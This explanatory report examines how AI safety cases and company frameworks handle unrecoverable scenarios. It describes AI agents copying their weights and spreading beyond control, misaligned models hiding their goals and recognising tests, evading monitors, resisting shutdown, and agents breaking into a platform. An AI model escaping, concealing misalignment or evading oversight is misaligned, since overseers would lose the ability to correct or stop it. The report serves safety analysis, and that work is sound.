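# Unrecoverable scenarios in AI threat models and safety cases

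## What are unrecoverable scenarios, and what does it mean to leave them out?

In the study of AI risk, an unrecoverable scenario is a course of events that, once begun, no available safeguard or response would stop or reverse before it did catastrophic harm. Most of the scenarios discussed involve loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Companies that develop the most capable systems publish documents about how their models might cause a catastrophe and what they will do to prevent it. Company boards or regulators may use these documents to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Much of their content concerns defences, so a scenario against which nobody has a defence has no obvious place in them, and a company may mention it, count it in its assessment, or leave it out.

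A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, by which route, and with what abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, treats threat models as plausible pathways to catastrophic harm. The most common ones in company policies are AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, AI that automates or strengthens cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) matches the threat model to what engineers in older industries call a "hazardous event", the term in international safety standards for an event that can cause harm.

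A safety framework is an AI company's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these frameworks as typically a set of if-then commitments, in which the company takes a stated safety or security measure if a model reaches a stated threshold. METR counted twelve companies with such policies in December 2025.

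A safety case is narrower. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that one system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Feakins and colleagues trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) borrows its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard. Even a company that has fully followed its own safety framework doesn't have a safety case until it explains why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable, as Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety cases for frontier AI*.

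### From objective to evidence

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough". In their illustrative sketch, risk is unacceptable if the system has a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The arguments break that objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The sketch relies on an inability argument, which holds that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it falls short of a list of dangerous capabilities. Evidence must support the lowest-level claims: capability test results, reports from red teams (people whose job is to look for failures), and a record of which experts drew up the list and how. Throughout, the system is presumed unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

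Scope sets the conditions under which all this holds, and it matters most for excluded scenarios. Buhl and colleagues want the developer to specify the system, how people will get access to it, and which later changes would call for a new safety case. They also want the developer to state any other restrictions, such as how long the case stays valid, which uses it doesn't cover, and what the developer is assuming (for instance, that a safeguard resists attempts to trick the model into misbehaving). The scope is therefore the obvious place for a developer to record that it has excluded a scenario.

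Scenarios can also be left out without any record. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a procedure in which the developer first turns the vague claim that the system "won't cause a catastrophe" into a list of specific unacceptable outcomes. The developer then states assumptions about the setting, such as that outsiders cannot steal the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), and uses the remaining steps to argue that the listed outcomes will not happen. If an outcome is missing from the list, the safety case contains no statement about it for a reviewer to challenge, as there would be if a written assumption had ruled it out.

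Clymer and colleagues relay the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's worry that safety arguments often lack important threat models and that evaluators may not notice the gap. As a remedy, they propose a "risk case", in which independent experts argue the other side. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities have already reviewed and rejected risk cases. That may be a good reason to doubt the remedy, but it doesn't address Leveson's worry.

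### What mitigation leaves behind

A mitigation is any measure that makes a harmful event less likely or less severe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses the term strictly, excluding risk acceptance and the transfer of risk to somebody else (for example, through insurance), neither of which reduces the harm. Under this definition, a developer who openly accepts a risk has not mitigated it.

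Residual risk is the risk that remains after all mitigations are in place. According to Feakins and colleagues, safety engineers usually try to eliminate a hazard first. If they can't, they reduce its likelihood or severity, then document the remaining risk so that a "risk owner" can decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it.

Residual risk includes both the risk that gets past a defence and the entire risk from scenarios that no mitigation addresses. Feakins and colleagues give an example of the first kind. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported a training method that cut scheming, the covert pursuit of aims the developer did not intend, from over 10% to under 1%, and whatever scheming remains after the training is residual. Unrecoverable scenarios are often of the second kind.

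### Unrecoverable by whom, and from when

People might call several kinds of AI scenario unrecoverable, and these correspond roughly to three threats to an office building with sprinklers. The building has no defence against a meteorite, and nobody can stop one once it is on its way down. The sprinklers won't stop a wildfire either, but the fire service might. A detector and a shut-off valve can prevent a gas explosion, but once the gas has ignited, nothing will bring the building back.

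There may be AI scenarios that no one could stop. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts incidents by whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible", and uses "impossible" literally. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) rates events by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Its middle category covers events that people could contain, perhaps with great difficulty. Its top category covers events that are permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction.

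Other scenarios could be stopped, but not by the developer. For the worst incidents that people could still contain, Gruetzemacher lists measures such as shutting down networks, denying the AI system computing infrastructure and, at the extreme, switching off power. No AI company can order these measures. A scenario of this kind is recoverable by the strict definition, but for the company's own safety case it is just like the meteorite, because none of the company's safeguards would work. The outcome would depend on whether anyone outside the company has the authority and a plan to stop it.

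Then there are scenarios that people could prevent but could not reverse once begun. Engineers of self-driving cars have a formal version of this. In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a loss is reversible if the system can get back to a normal state within a finite time and without permanent damage. Property damage and human injury both count as irreversible by that test, which shows how low a bar irreversibility is on its own. An unrecoverable scenario has to be catastrophic as well. (Nor does permanence imply the worst outcome: Gruetzemacher notes that a permanent loss of control need not end in extinction.)

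These categories overlap, since someone could have prevented most of the events that nobody could stop once they had started. Unlike the building's owner, who can't control whether a meteorite falls, an AI developer has a say in whether the model exists.

Published definitions of loss of control differ on whether control can be regained, so a document that uses the term may not cover unrecoverable scenarios. Stix and colleagues found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat loss of control as irreversible. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* specifies "no clear path to regaining control", while the definition that Gruetzemacher quotes from the same report also includes cases where regaining control is possible but very expensive. A company can therefore truthfully say that it addresses loss of control when it means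 only the cases it could contain. Which AI scenarios might be unrecoverable is a separate and more contested question.

### Out of the plan, out of the estimate

A building owner who installs no meteorite shield has left meteorites out of the plan by designing no mitigation for them. Nearly everyone would agree with that choice. Suppose the owner then tells a prospective tenant the yearly chance that something destroys the building, and calculates it by adding up the chances from fires, floods and gas leaks alone. The owner has now left meteorites out of the estimate too, because the total omits their probability and harm.

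People can make these choices separately. An insurer can price in meteorites without building a shield, and an owner can fit a lightning rod without working out the odds of lightning. Leaving meteorites out of the risk estimate changes it too little to matter to a tenant. Other omissions may change it a lot, and then the tenant is relying on a figure that covers only fires, floods and gas leaks while believing it covers everything.

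The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has guidance on uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessment, a method that builds up a plant's total risk from the accident sequences that analysts have modelled. The guidance (NUREG-1855) distinguishes contributors to risk that analysts know about and leave out from those that nobody has recognised. If a known contributor is missing and bears on a decision, analysts must either extend the model or run a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that it would not matter, rather than report the total without it. No such calculation is possible for unrecognised contributors, so the NRC relies on other protections, such as safety margins. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, add that these totals are systematically too low because the calculation treats the list of causes as complete.

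AI safety cases seldom contain a total of this kind. The vast majority are qualitative, according to Feakins and colleagues. The distinction still applies, because "the risk of catastrophe is very low" is also an estimate, and a scenario can be left out of it just as it can be left out of a number.

### The grounds for leaving a scenario out

A writer can give four reasons for leaving a scenario out. The most familiar is that the scenario is too unlikely. The NRC notes that analysts omit some factors because they believe the contribution is negligible, but what counts as negligible depends on the limit chosen for acceptable risk. Clymer and colleagues offer 0.1% over a deployment period as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe, while the sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses one in ten million per year. If the deployment period is a year, the first illustrative limit is ten thousand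 times the second, and a scenario with a yearly chance of one in a million would fall far below the first but be ten times the second. Clymer and colleagues argue that the limit should fall as the harm grows, so that total human disempowerment has a much lower limit than an accident with dozens of deaths. Feakins and colleagues add that the severity of an existential harm looks infinite, in which case even a negligible probability does not obviously make the risk small.

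A scenario may instead be left out because it is too poorly understood. The NRC gives examples from nuclear plants, where analysts typically leave out the effects of ageing and organisational factors because they have no agreed way to model them. This lack of knowledge can explain why there is no plan or risk estimate for a scenario, but it can't justify a low estimate because it isn't evidence of how dangerous the scenario is.

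The scenario may be someone else's responsibility, as the wildfire is the fire service's. Buhl and colleagues make a similar point when they write that a stated scope may help governments, or developers who build products on the model, address risks that the safety case does not cover. This works if the other party has accepted that responsibility. Even then, giving someone else the duty to mitigate the risk does not by itself change the tenant's chance of losing the building.

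Last, a scenario may be left out because it is beyond any mitigation. Gruetzemacher states this reason most plainly, saying that "impossible" scenarios implicitly need no plan for response or recovery. This is sensible, since there is little point in rehearsing a response that cannot work, but it covers only what happens after the scenario has begun. Gruetzemacher also recommends prevention for these same scenarios, with measures such as hardware that blocks unauthorised commands to autonomous systems and human-controlled physical switches that quickly shut down energy infrastructure. The hope is that such measures would move a scenario from "impossible" to "extremely costly".

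Before a model exists, its developer can almost always do something about a scenario, because it can stop development, an option the building's owner lacks. METR and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) both quote a passage in Meta's safety framework that commits the company to stop development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and "cannot be mitigated". The passage treats the lack of a mitigation as a reason to stop, though elsewhere it is used as a reason to leave the scenario out. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies.

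Writers often give one of these reasons when critics suspect another. Usually, critics suspect that the writers called a scenario too unlikely because they had no answer to it. Published text can rarely settle this, because it shows what the writers covered but not why. Leveson's worry doesn't depend on bad motives either, since people overlook things. Checking the stated reason is more productive. Writers who call a scenario too unlikely should give a probability estimate, or at least an argument that bounds the probability. Writers who say a scenario is someone else's responsibility should name that party, and the party should have agreed to take it on.

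The reason for leaving a scenario out has to be checked each time, because it may no longer hold. AISI wrote in 2024 that existing models lacked the capabilities for irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough to show they were safe in that respect. It also acknowledged that nobody could yet write a full safety case for loss of control with much more advanced models. The first point is a version of "too unlikely", and it held only for the models of that year. The second is a version of "too poorly understood", a problem that better models don't remove. A developer who cited the 2024 text today as a reason to set loss of control aside would have to say which of the two it meant.

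## Which AI scenarios might be beyond recovery?

The loss of a model's weights, through theft or the developer's own publication, is preventable, but it is the clearest example of something an AI developer cannot undo. Recovery would require deleting every copy, including those whose holders never admit to having one, and no company or government can do that. The copies cause harm only if someone runs the model and misuses it, or if the model acts badly while running. A catastrophe could therefore still be prevented after the weights spread, but people other than the developer would have to prevent it.

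Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands is a brittle policy, because it relies on a single chokepoint, and that governments should invest in defences spread across society. How much harm people could do with a model also depends a lot on the model itself. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. If society could stop one as it tried to do harm, even open release of its weights would no longer be an existential risk. Otherwise, the last chance to prevent the catastrophe would have come before the leak.

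### Agents on other people's computers

An AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by using software tools, may get onto computers that its developer doesn't run. If the agent still depends on a model in the developer's data centre, the developer can switch that model off. Recovery is harder if the agent has taken a copy of the weights, because every running copy must then be found and removed. If the copies are on a few rented servers, the servers' owner could do this, but if they have spread across many countries, governments and network operators would have to work together.

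They may start late. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response, and they warn that containment may fail if the AI gains resources before anyone detects it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials during a global cyberattack. They learned only in the second turn, about a week into the game, that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. Working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need. (The week was the designers' choice, so it is no measure of how long a real investigation would take.)

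Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, considered the worst version of this scenario, in which the AI has spread around the world or soon will, and the authorities have judged it a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat. Vermeer picked three responses that might reach the whole globe and be carried out by the United States alone at short notice, then asked what would have to be true for each to work.

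The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics the AI runs on. Vermeer estimates that 50 to 100 detonations would cover the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and that about 150 would cover a tenth of the world's land. Buildings shield the equipment inside them, and nobody can measure how much without setting off a real pulse. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike. People would also lose the electricity and communications they would need to fight whatever was left of the AI.

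Shutting down the internet looks less destructive, but it would be hard because the internet has few central points of failure. The easiest target is the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its root servers have their headquarters in the United States. But a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Vermeer considers it impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet in time. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

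The remaining option is to send other AI programs after the rogue AI, either to use up the computing power it needs or to hunt it down and delete it. Vermeer rates this as relatively more likely to work, though highly speculative. A hunter program could use whole data centres while the rogue AI scavenged for computing power. But the hunter would need enough independence to win while staying under human control, which may not be possible.

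Vermeer concludes that existing tools may well not work, that countries should plan together before a crisis, and that the lack of good responses makes prevention more important. This is weaker than saying that nobody could stop such an AI. The study leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. Vermeer also expects that coordination before a crisis could make other options available. The study does show that the United States, acting alone and at short notice, has no reliable way to stop such an AI.

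Stopping the AI by wrecking the power grid would hardly count as a recovery, because that would itself be a catastrophe. Others could stop escaped agents at first, even if the developer can't. But if the agents spread far enough before anyone acts, there may be no way to stop them without doing unacceptable harm.

### Misalignment that nobody notices

A misaligned AI system acts on aims its developers did not intend. If the misalignment goes undetected, the developer still has a working off switch but sees no reason to use it. Recovery cannot begin until someone notices the problem, and only the developer and any outside evaluators it lets in can examine the system closely enough to notice it.

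That gets harder when the system is more capable than the people checking it, because passing a test could mean either that the system is safe or that it recognised the test. There is some evidence that this is a practical problem. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported that its Mythos model privately considered that it might be under test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite. The figure rose sharply in the tests most relevant here, such as those for resistance to shutdown. A model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would, so the 29% isn't a rate of deception, but the suspicion makes good behaviour in those tests weaker evidence of safety. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues more broadly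 that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

Warning systems have the same difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out five warning levels. The lowest is normal operation, with no observed indicators of loss of control in research, testing or production. Both a safe system and a misaligned one that hid its misalignment well would fit that description.

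This scenario is recoverable while the system is still confined to the developer's computers, because the developer could shut it down at any time. Once the system acts, recovery depends on what it can reach, and in the worst case the world is left with Vermeer's three options. Undetected misalignment is dangerous mainly because nobody stops the system while doing so is still easy.

### An engineered pathogen

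If an AI helps someone make a biological weapon, its part may be over before the harm begins. A developer can train its model to refuse such requests and can close suspicious accounts, but once someone has released a pathogen, nothing the developer does to the model will slow the outbreak. Recovery would require health authorities to detect the disease, limit its spread and provide treatments or vaccines. Although the deaths would be permanent, society might still recover from an outbreak that the developer has no way to stop.

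The literature on loss of control gives only a hint about whether a pathogen could be bad enough that health authorities would fail too. Two of the twelve detailed scenarios that Stix and colleagues collected for Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook* are engineered pandemics, and both are classed as events that people could contain, perhaps at great cost. But the *Playbook* groups scenarios by how they end, so the grouping can't show that pandemics are containable. A pandemic that killed everyone would appear under human extinction instead.

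### Control given up a little at a time

In the last candidate scenario, people lose control without anything breaking. They hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until they can no longer take them back. *Engineering a Safer World*, which applies Leveson's ideas, treats loss of control more as an unfolding process, or even a vicious cycle, than as one decisive moment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on warning shots quotes "Gradually, and then suddenly," Hemingway's line about how people go bankrupt.

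Almost any concession can be reversed on its own. A bank that lets an AI approve loans can go back to human loan officers. But reversing thousands of concessions would require many firms and governments to act at about the same time, and whoever went first would be at a disadvantage to rivals that kept using AI. No AI developer could organise this. Governments could try, but they would have no obvious moment to declare an emergency. The scenario is therefore recoverable at first by actors other than the developer, but it may stop being recoverable at a point that nobody can identify.

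Evidence about how fast this could happen is indirect. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says this adoption mostly bypassed institutions. That suggests people won't wait for a formal decision before relying on AI, but it doesn't show that they have lost control, since doctors can ignore a chatbot's advice. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argues that delegating work to agents isn't a slippery slope to a takeover, because many of the techniques people use to supervise each other also work on AI agents.

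Gradual loss of control may deserve more systematic study than it has had. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) uses a method from safety engineering to trace how control fails, but so far only for a simple arrangement, without the many interacting agents that a gradual loss would probably involve. In *AI going rogue?* (2025), Bareis, Ackerl and Heil want researchers to focus less on the worst possible outcome and more on how AI is embedded in society. They want to correct what they see as speculation about extinction, but their advice would also suit anyone who worries about gradual loss of control.

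### Apollo's degrees of loss of control

The *Playbook* comes closest to surveying how severe the imagined scenarios are. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official or expert definitions of loss of control. Only 12 gave enough detail to estimate the economic damage. The estimates range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, the top of the scale, where Stix and colleagues place human extinction.

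They then drew two boundaries, which create three categories. Events below about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US assessment of national risks, are "deviations". For example, an AI agent deletes a company's database and someone stops it cheaply. None of the 12 scenarios is a deviation. Eight are "bounded", meaning they can be contained, and four are "strict", meaning they are permanent. All four strict scenarios end in human extinction.

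The counts reflect what people have written about, and the *Playbook* gives no likelihoods, so this does not mean that a third of loss-of-control scenarios are unrecoverable. Stix and colleagues also note that extinction scenarios are unusually easy to put a price on, which may have helped them pass the test for detail.

The way Stix and colleagues measured persistence is a more serious problem for the question of recovery. The scenarios rarely include much information about persistence, so they used the damage estimate for severity to score it as well. Every scenario therefore gets the same score on both scales, and the most severe ones are automatically rated the hardest to stop. The method cannot identify a terrible event that people could halt quickly, or a milder one that they could never halt. Stix and colleagues list such cases as a subject for future research.

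The *Playbook* also forecasts that economic and strategic pressure will probably lead people to give capable systems wide access to important infrastructure. Society would then reach a "state of vulnerability" in which a single trigger, either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, could cause loss of control. Because nobody can guarantee that such a trigger will never occur, Stix and colleagues think it highly likely that society would eventually face a loss of control. They recommend restricting where AI systems work, what they can access and what they may do. If the state of vulnerability arrives anyway, they want society to use monitoring, control measures and emergency plans to prevent loss of control indefinitely.

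Going from "nobody can rule it out" to "it will probably happen" requires an assumption about how the risk changes over time. If the chance of a trigger stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century is about 63%. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance that one ever happens stays below 2%. Which of these is closer to the truth depends on whether safeguards improve faster than the systems they guard. The forecast also covers bounded events as well as strict ones, so even if it is right, it doesn't imply that the loss of control would be unrecoverable.

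### Will there be a second chance?

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect dangerous behaviour to become visible early, a view they call the continuity hypothesis. Their main evidence is a run of incidents in 2026, including one in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done when their behaviour became public, and the public reacted fiercely. Kapoor and Narayanan believe that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. They reject the assumption that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself, and want society to identify particular dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, and build defences against each.

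They don't claim that this will happen by itself. Their earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), held that people could keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. By September 2026 they saw an urgent need for technical and policy measures. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to dangers that arise before release, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. These concessions are substantial because each of these problems shortens the time between a visible failure and a serious one.

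The AI Futures Project, replying to the 2025 essay and not the later one, thinks the whole approach fails once AI begins to improve itself. It expects the resulting systems to be so capable that any list of things AI can't do becomes irrelevant. It agrees that progress will be continuous but doesn't find this reassuring, noting that Mount Everest is continuous too and "you still wouldn't want to ski down it." The point about continuity seems right, since continuous progress guarantees intermediate stages but not that they will last long enough for anyone to respond. The evidence for such a large jump in capability is much weaker. AI companies already use AI to speed up their own research, but the AI Futures Project's prediction about where this leads rests on a model of future progress.

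Kapoor and Narayanan have the firmer evidence about present systems because the incidents of 2026 actually happened. But these incidents came to light because the agents hid badly, so they provide little evidence about how often agents hide well. They are also weaker evidence about the much more capable systems that are in dispute.

An incident in which serious harm was the first visible sign of trouble would count against Kapoor and Narayanan. So would an AI's escape from a company that had properly applied the known control methods. The opposing view is harder to test, because the systems it concerns may not exist yet and decisive confirmation would come too late to be useful. Still, it would lose credibility if AI took over most AI research and capabilities did not accelerate sharply, or if agents stayed bad at concealment as they got better at everything else. Developers could check part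 of this now by planting known misbehaviour in successive models and measuring how much of it their monitors catch. If the share fell as the models improved, there would be reason to doubt that warnings will keep coming.

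## Do company safety frameworks and the laws behind them leave such scenarios out?

AI companies mention most of the possible unrecoverable scenarios somewhere in their safety frameworks. They less often name a safeguard that would work against one, and their promises to stop if no safeguard works are weaker than they first appear. Companies usually don't plan for such scenarios, though they sometimes include them in their risk estimates.

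The frameworks change often, so it matters which version a critic has in mind. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect in May 2025, and version 3.4 (2026) in July 2026. OpenAI has two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's own rules for its most dangerous models, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May, it described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach. The table also covers the frameworks that Meta published in February 2025 and Google DeepMind in September 2025.

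| Framework | What the company leaves out | Stated reason | If safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Theft of model weights by states that target the company, by about ten other elite groups, or by employees with access to the systems that handle weights | For outsiders, tests should show that the model would add little to their abilities; for employees, none | Interim measures; failing those, withdraw the model, delete its weights or pause training |
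| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Cyberattacks and nuclear or radiological weapons have no threshold of their own; the strictest standards are only recommendations | The policy concentrates on the risks Anthropic prioritises most; one company cannot control its competitors | Delay in two situations; otherwise "strongly consider" a pause |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Persuasion; escape and self-replication, and nuclear and radiological weapons, get research but no thresholds | They fail at least one of five criteria | No release at the "High" level; no further development at "Critical" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
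| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Risks that are not "foreseeable and material" | The definition in California law | No deployment |
| Meta, 2025 | Harms that are neither immediate nor irremediable | They fail its criteria for catastrophic outcomes | Stop development |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Defences for models whose reasoning people can no longer monitor | Research is still under way | No general release without an adequate safety case |

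### What the law makes companies consider

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The list therefore explicitly includes loss of control, and the definition makes no exception for unrecoverable scenarios.

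The definition leaves some scenarios out, or at least in doubt. "Foreseeable" reasonably excludes dangers nobody could have thought of, but it is unclear whether it covers a danger that some experts expect and others dismiss, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. It is also unclear how unlikely a danger must be before it is no longer "material". A one-in-a-million yearly chance of human extinction amounts to about 8,000 deaths a year on average, even though it sounds immaterial.

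The clearest gap comes from the words "single incident", because a gradual loss of control may involve no single decision that does enough harm to count. OpenAI's wording is slightly wider, with harm from a single incident as one example of the severe harm it covers. Anthropic leaves the statutory definition to separate compliance documents and uses "catastrophic risk" in version 3.4 for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A gradual loss of control would fit that description more easily.

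The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more of the companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory must write scenarios for how each systemic risk (roughly, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models) could come about. It must also set criteria for how much risk it will accept, add a safety margin for what it doesn't know, and go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation.

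This is a sensible way to treat an unrecoverable scenario. A signatory with no safeguard against loss of control must either show that the risk is acceptable anyway or hold the model back. But signatories choose the criteria and the size of the margin themselves, so one that sets a lenient limit can comply without being very safe.

OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a capability threshold, even without direct evidence that it had. This is a prudent guard against underestimating a model, but it doesn't cover scenarios missing from the company's list, because no threshold has been set for them.

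### Irremediable harm as a reason to include a risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes close to making unrecoverability an entry requirement. OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
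- **Severe:** The harm could include thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** People could not cause the same outcome with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People would feel the harm at once, or it would be inevitable because there are no "feasible measures to remediate".

OpenAI credits Meta's February 2025 framework as a partial source for the list, and the framework describes harm that is immediate or beyond remedy in almost the same words. Both companies thus treated the lack of a remedy as a reason to include a risk, although other planners exclude risks on that basis.

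OpenAI began to track AI self-improvement separately partly because it considered a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration in AI capabilities "potentially irremediable". A model reaches the Critical level if it can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI fears that its oversight could not keep pace and that it might lose control of the system itself.

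Unrecoverable risks can be left out because a risk has to meet all five criteria, and these risks are often hard to measure. OpenAI put a model's ability to escape, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources in a lower tier called Research Categories, because it considered the threat models too immature. It also put a model's ability to undermine its safeguards in that tier. These abilities are close to the scenarios in which agents spread across other people's computers or hide their misalignment.

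OpenAI does address the lower tier, but its rules for these poorly understood risks are weaker than its rules for the well-understood ones it tracks. If a model has a dangerous tracked capability and also undermines safeguards, the argument for its safety has to hold up despite that behaviour. But if a model could escape and replicate without help from a tracked capability, the only response listed is to make escape a tracked category, and no halt or safeguard follows until OpenAI has done that.

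OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. It argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions and that the risk didn't fit its criteria. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to do part of the work but denied that this "get[s] OpenAI off the hook". The objection is strongest for the most persuasive models. OpenAI's original Critical threshold for persuasion described content that could move almost anyone to act on a belief, and a model with that ability might persuade the people meant to control it.

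OpenAI returned to the subject a year later because the EU code requires it. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and describes the company's approach to it as exploratory. OpenAI expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing before it. The company estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but is still working out how to assess manipulation, so its estimates largely leave that risk out.

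### The employee with access to the weights

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework contains an unusually explicit exclusion. The company grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and the security half of level 3 (ASL-3) was meant to protect model weights from theft. ASL-3 applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

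The policy listed the attackers ASL-3 had to stop, including criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted attacks. It left out states that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten other groups with the resources of a state. Anthropic's reason was that further tests should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm. This makes sense as long as the tests support it, because a government with its own weapons laboratories would gain little from a model that can help a novice.

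Anthropic promised strong controls against "basic insider risk" but put sophisticated and state-compromised insiders out of scope. A footnote defines "sophisticated" entirely by access, covering any insider who has persistent access to the systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. The exclusion therefore applies to many employees, including ordinary engineers with the right permissions.

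Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision in its public history of the policy. Before version 2.2, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change in wording is small, but it drops the requirement that a state be involved, which greatly widens the group of excluded insiders.

The footnote gives no reason for excluding these employees, and the reason given for states doesn't apply well to them. One can argue that a state that has recruited an insider gains little from the model. But an employee acting alone could give the weights to anyone, including the terrorists and criminals ASL-3 was supposed to stop, and Anthropic would have no way to get the copies back.

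Anthropic could reply that people who run the systems need access to them, that no company can rule out theft by a trusted employee, and that the footnote also commits it to stronger protections at higher safety levels. These points are reasonable and explain why the risk is hard to remove, but Anthropic would still need to show that the remaining risk is small.

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 eight days after the change, for its model Claude Opus 4. The timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic narrowed the standard in order to meet it. We can't tell from the published text, but the exclusion has the same effect whatever the motive. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to restrict or even delete a model if it could not meet ASL-3. Because ASL-3 did not cover theft by a well-placed employee, Anthropic could meet the standard in full without an adequate defence against such theft, and the lack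 of one would never trigger the requirement to restrict or delete the model.

Anthropic's version 3.4 covers insiders again, with a standard that is stricter but less binding. Once AI can automate research or dramatically speed it up, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including threats from staff, but it doesn't guarantee that this will meet the recommendation.

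### Beyond the reach of monitoring

The *Frontier Governance Framework* also describes a model that its developer could not reliably monitor. OpenAI divides loss-of-control risk into three tiers by what a model can do. A Tier 1 model can deceive people only in narrow situations that testers set up to encourage deception. A Tier 2 model works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests.

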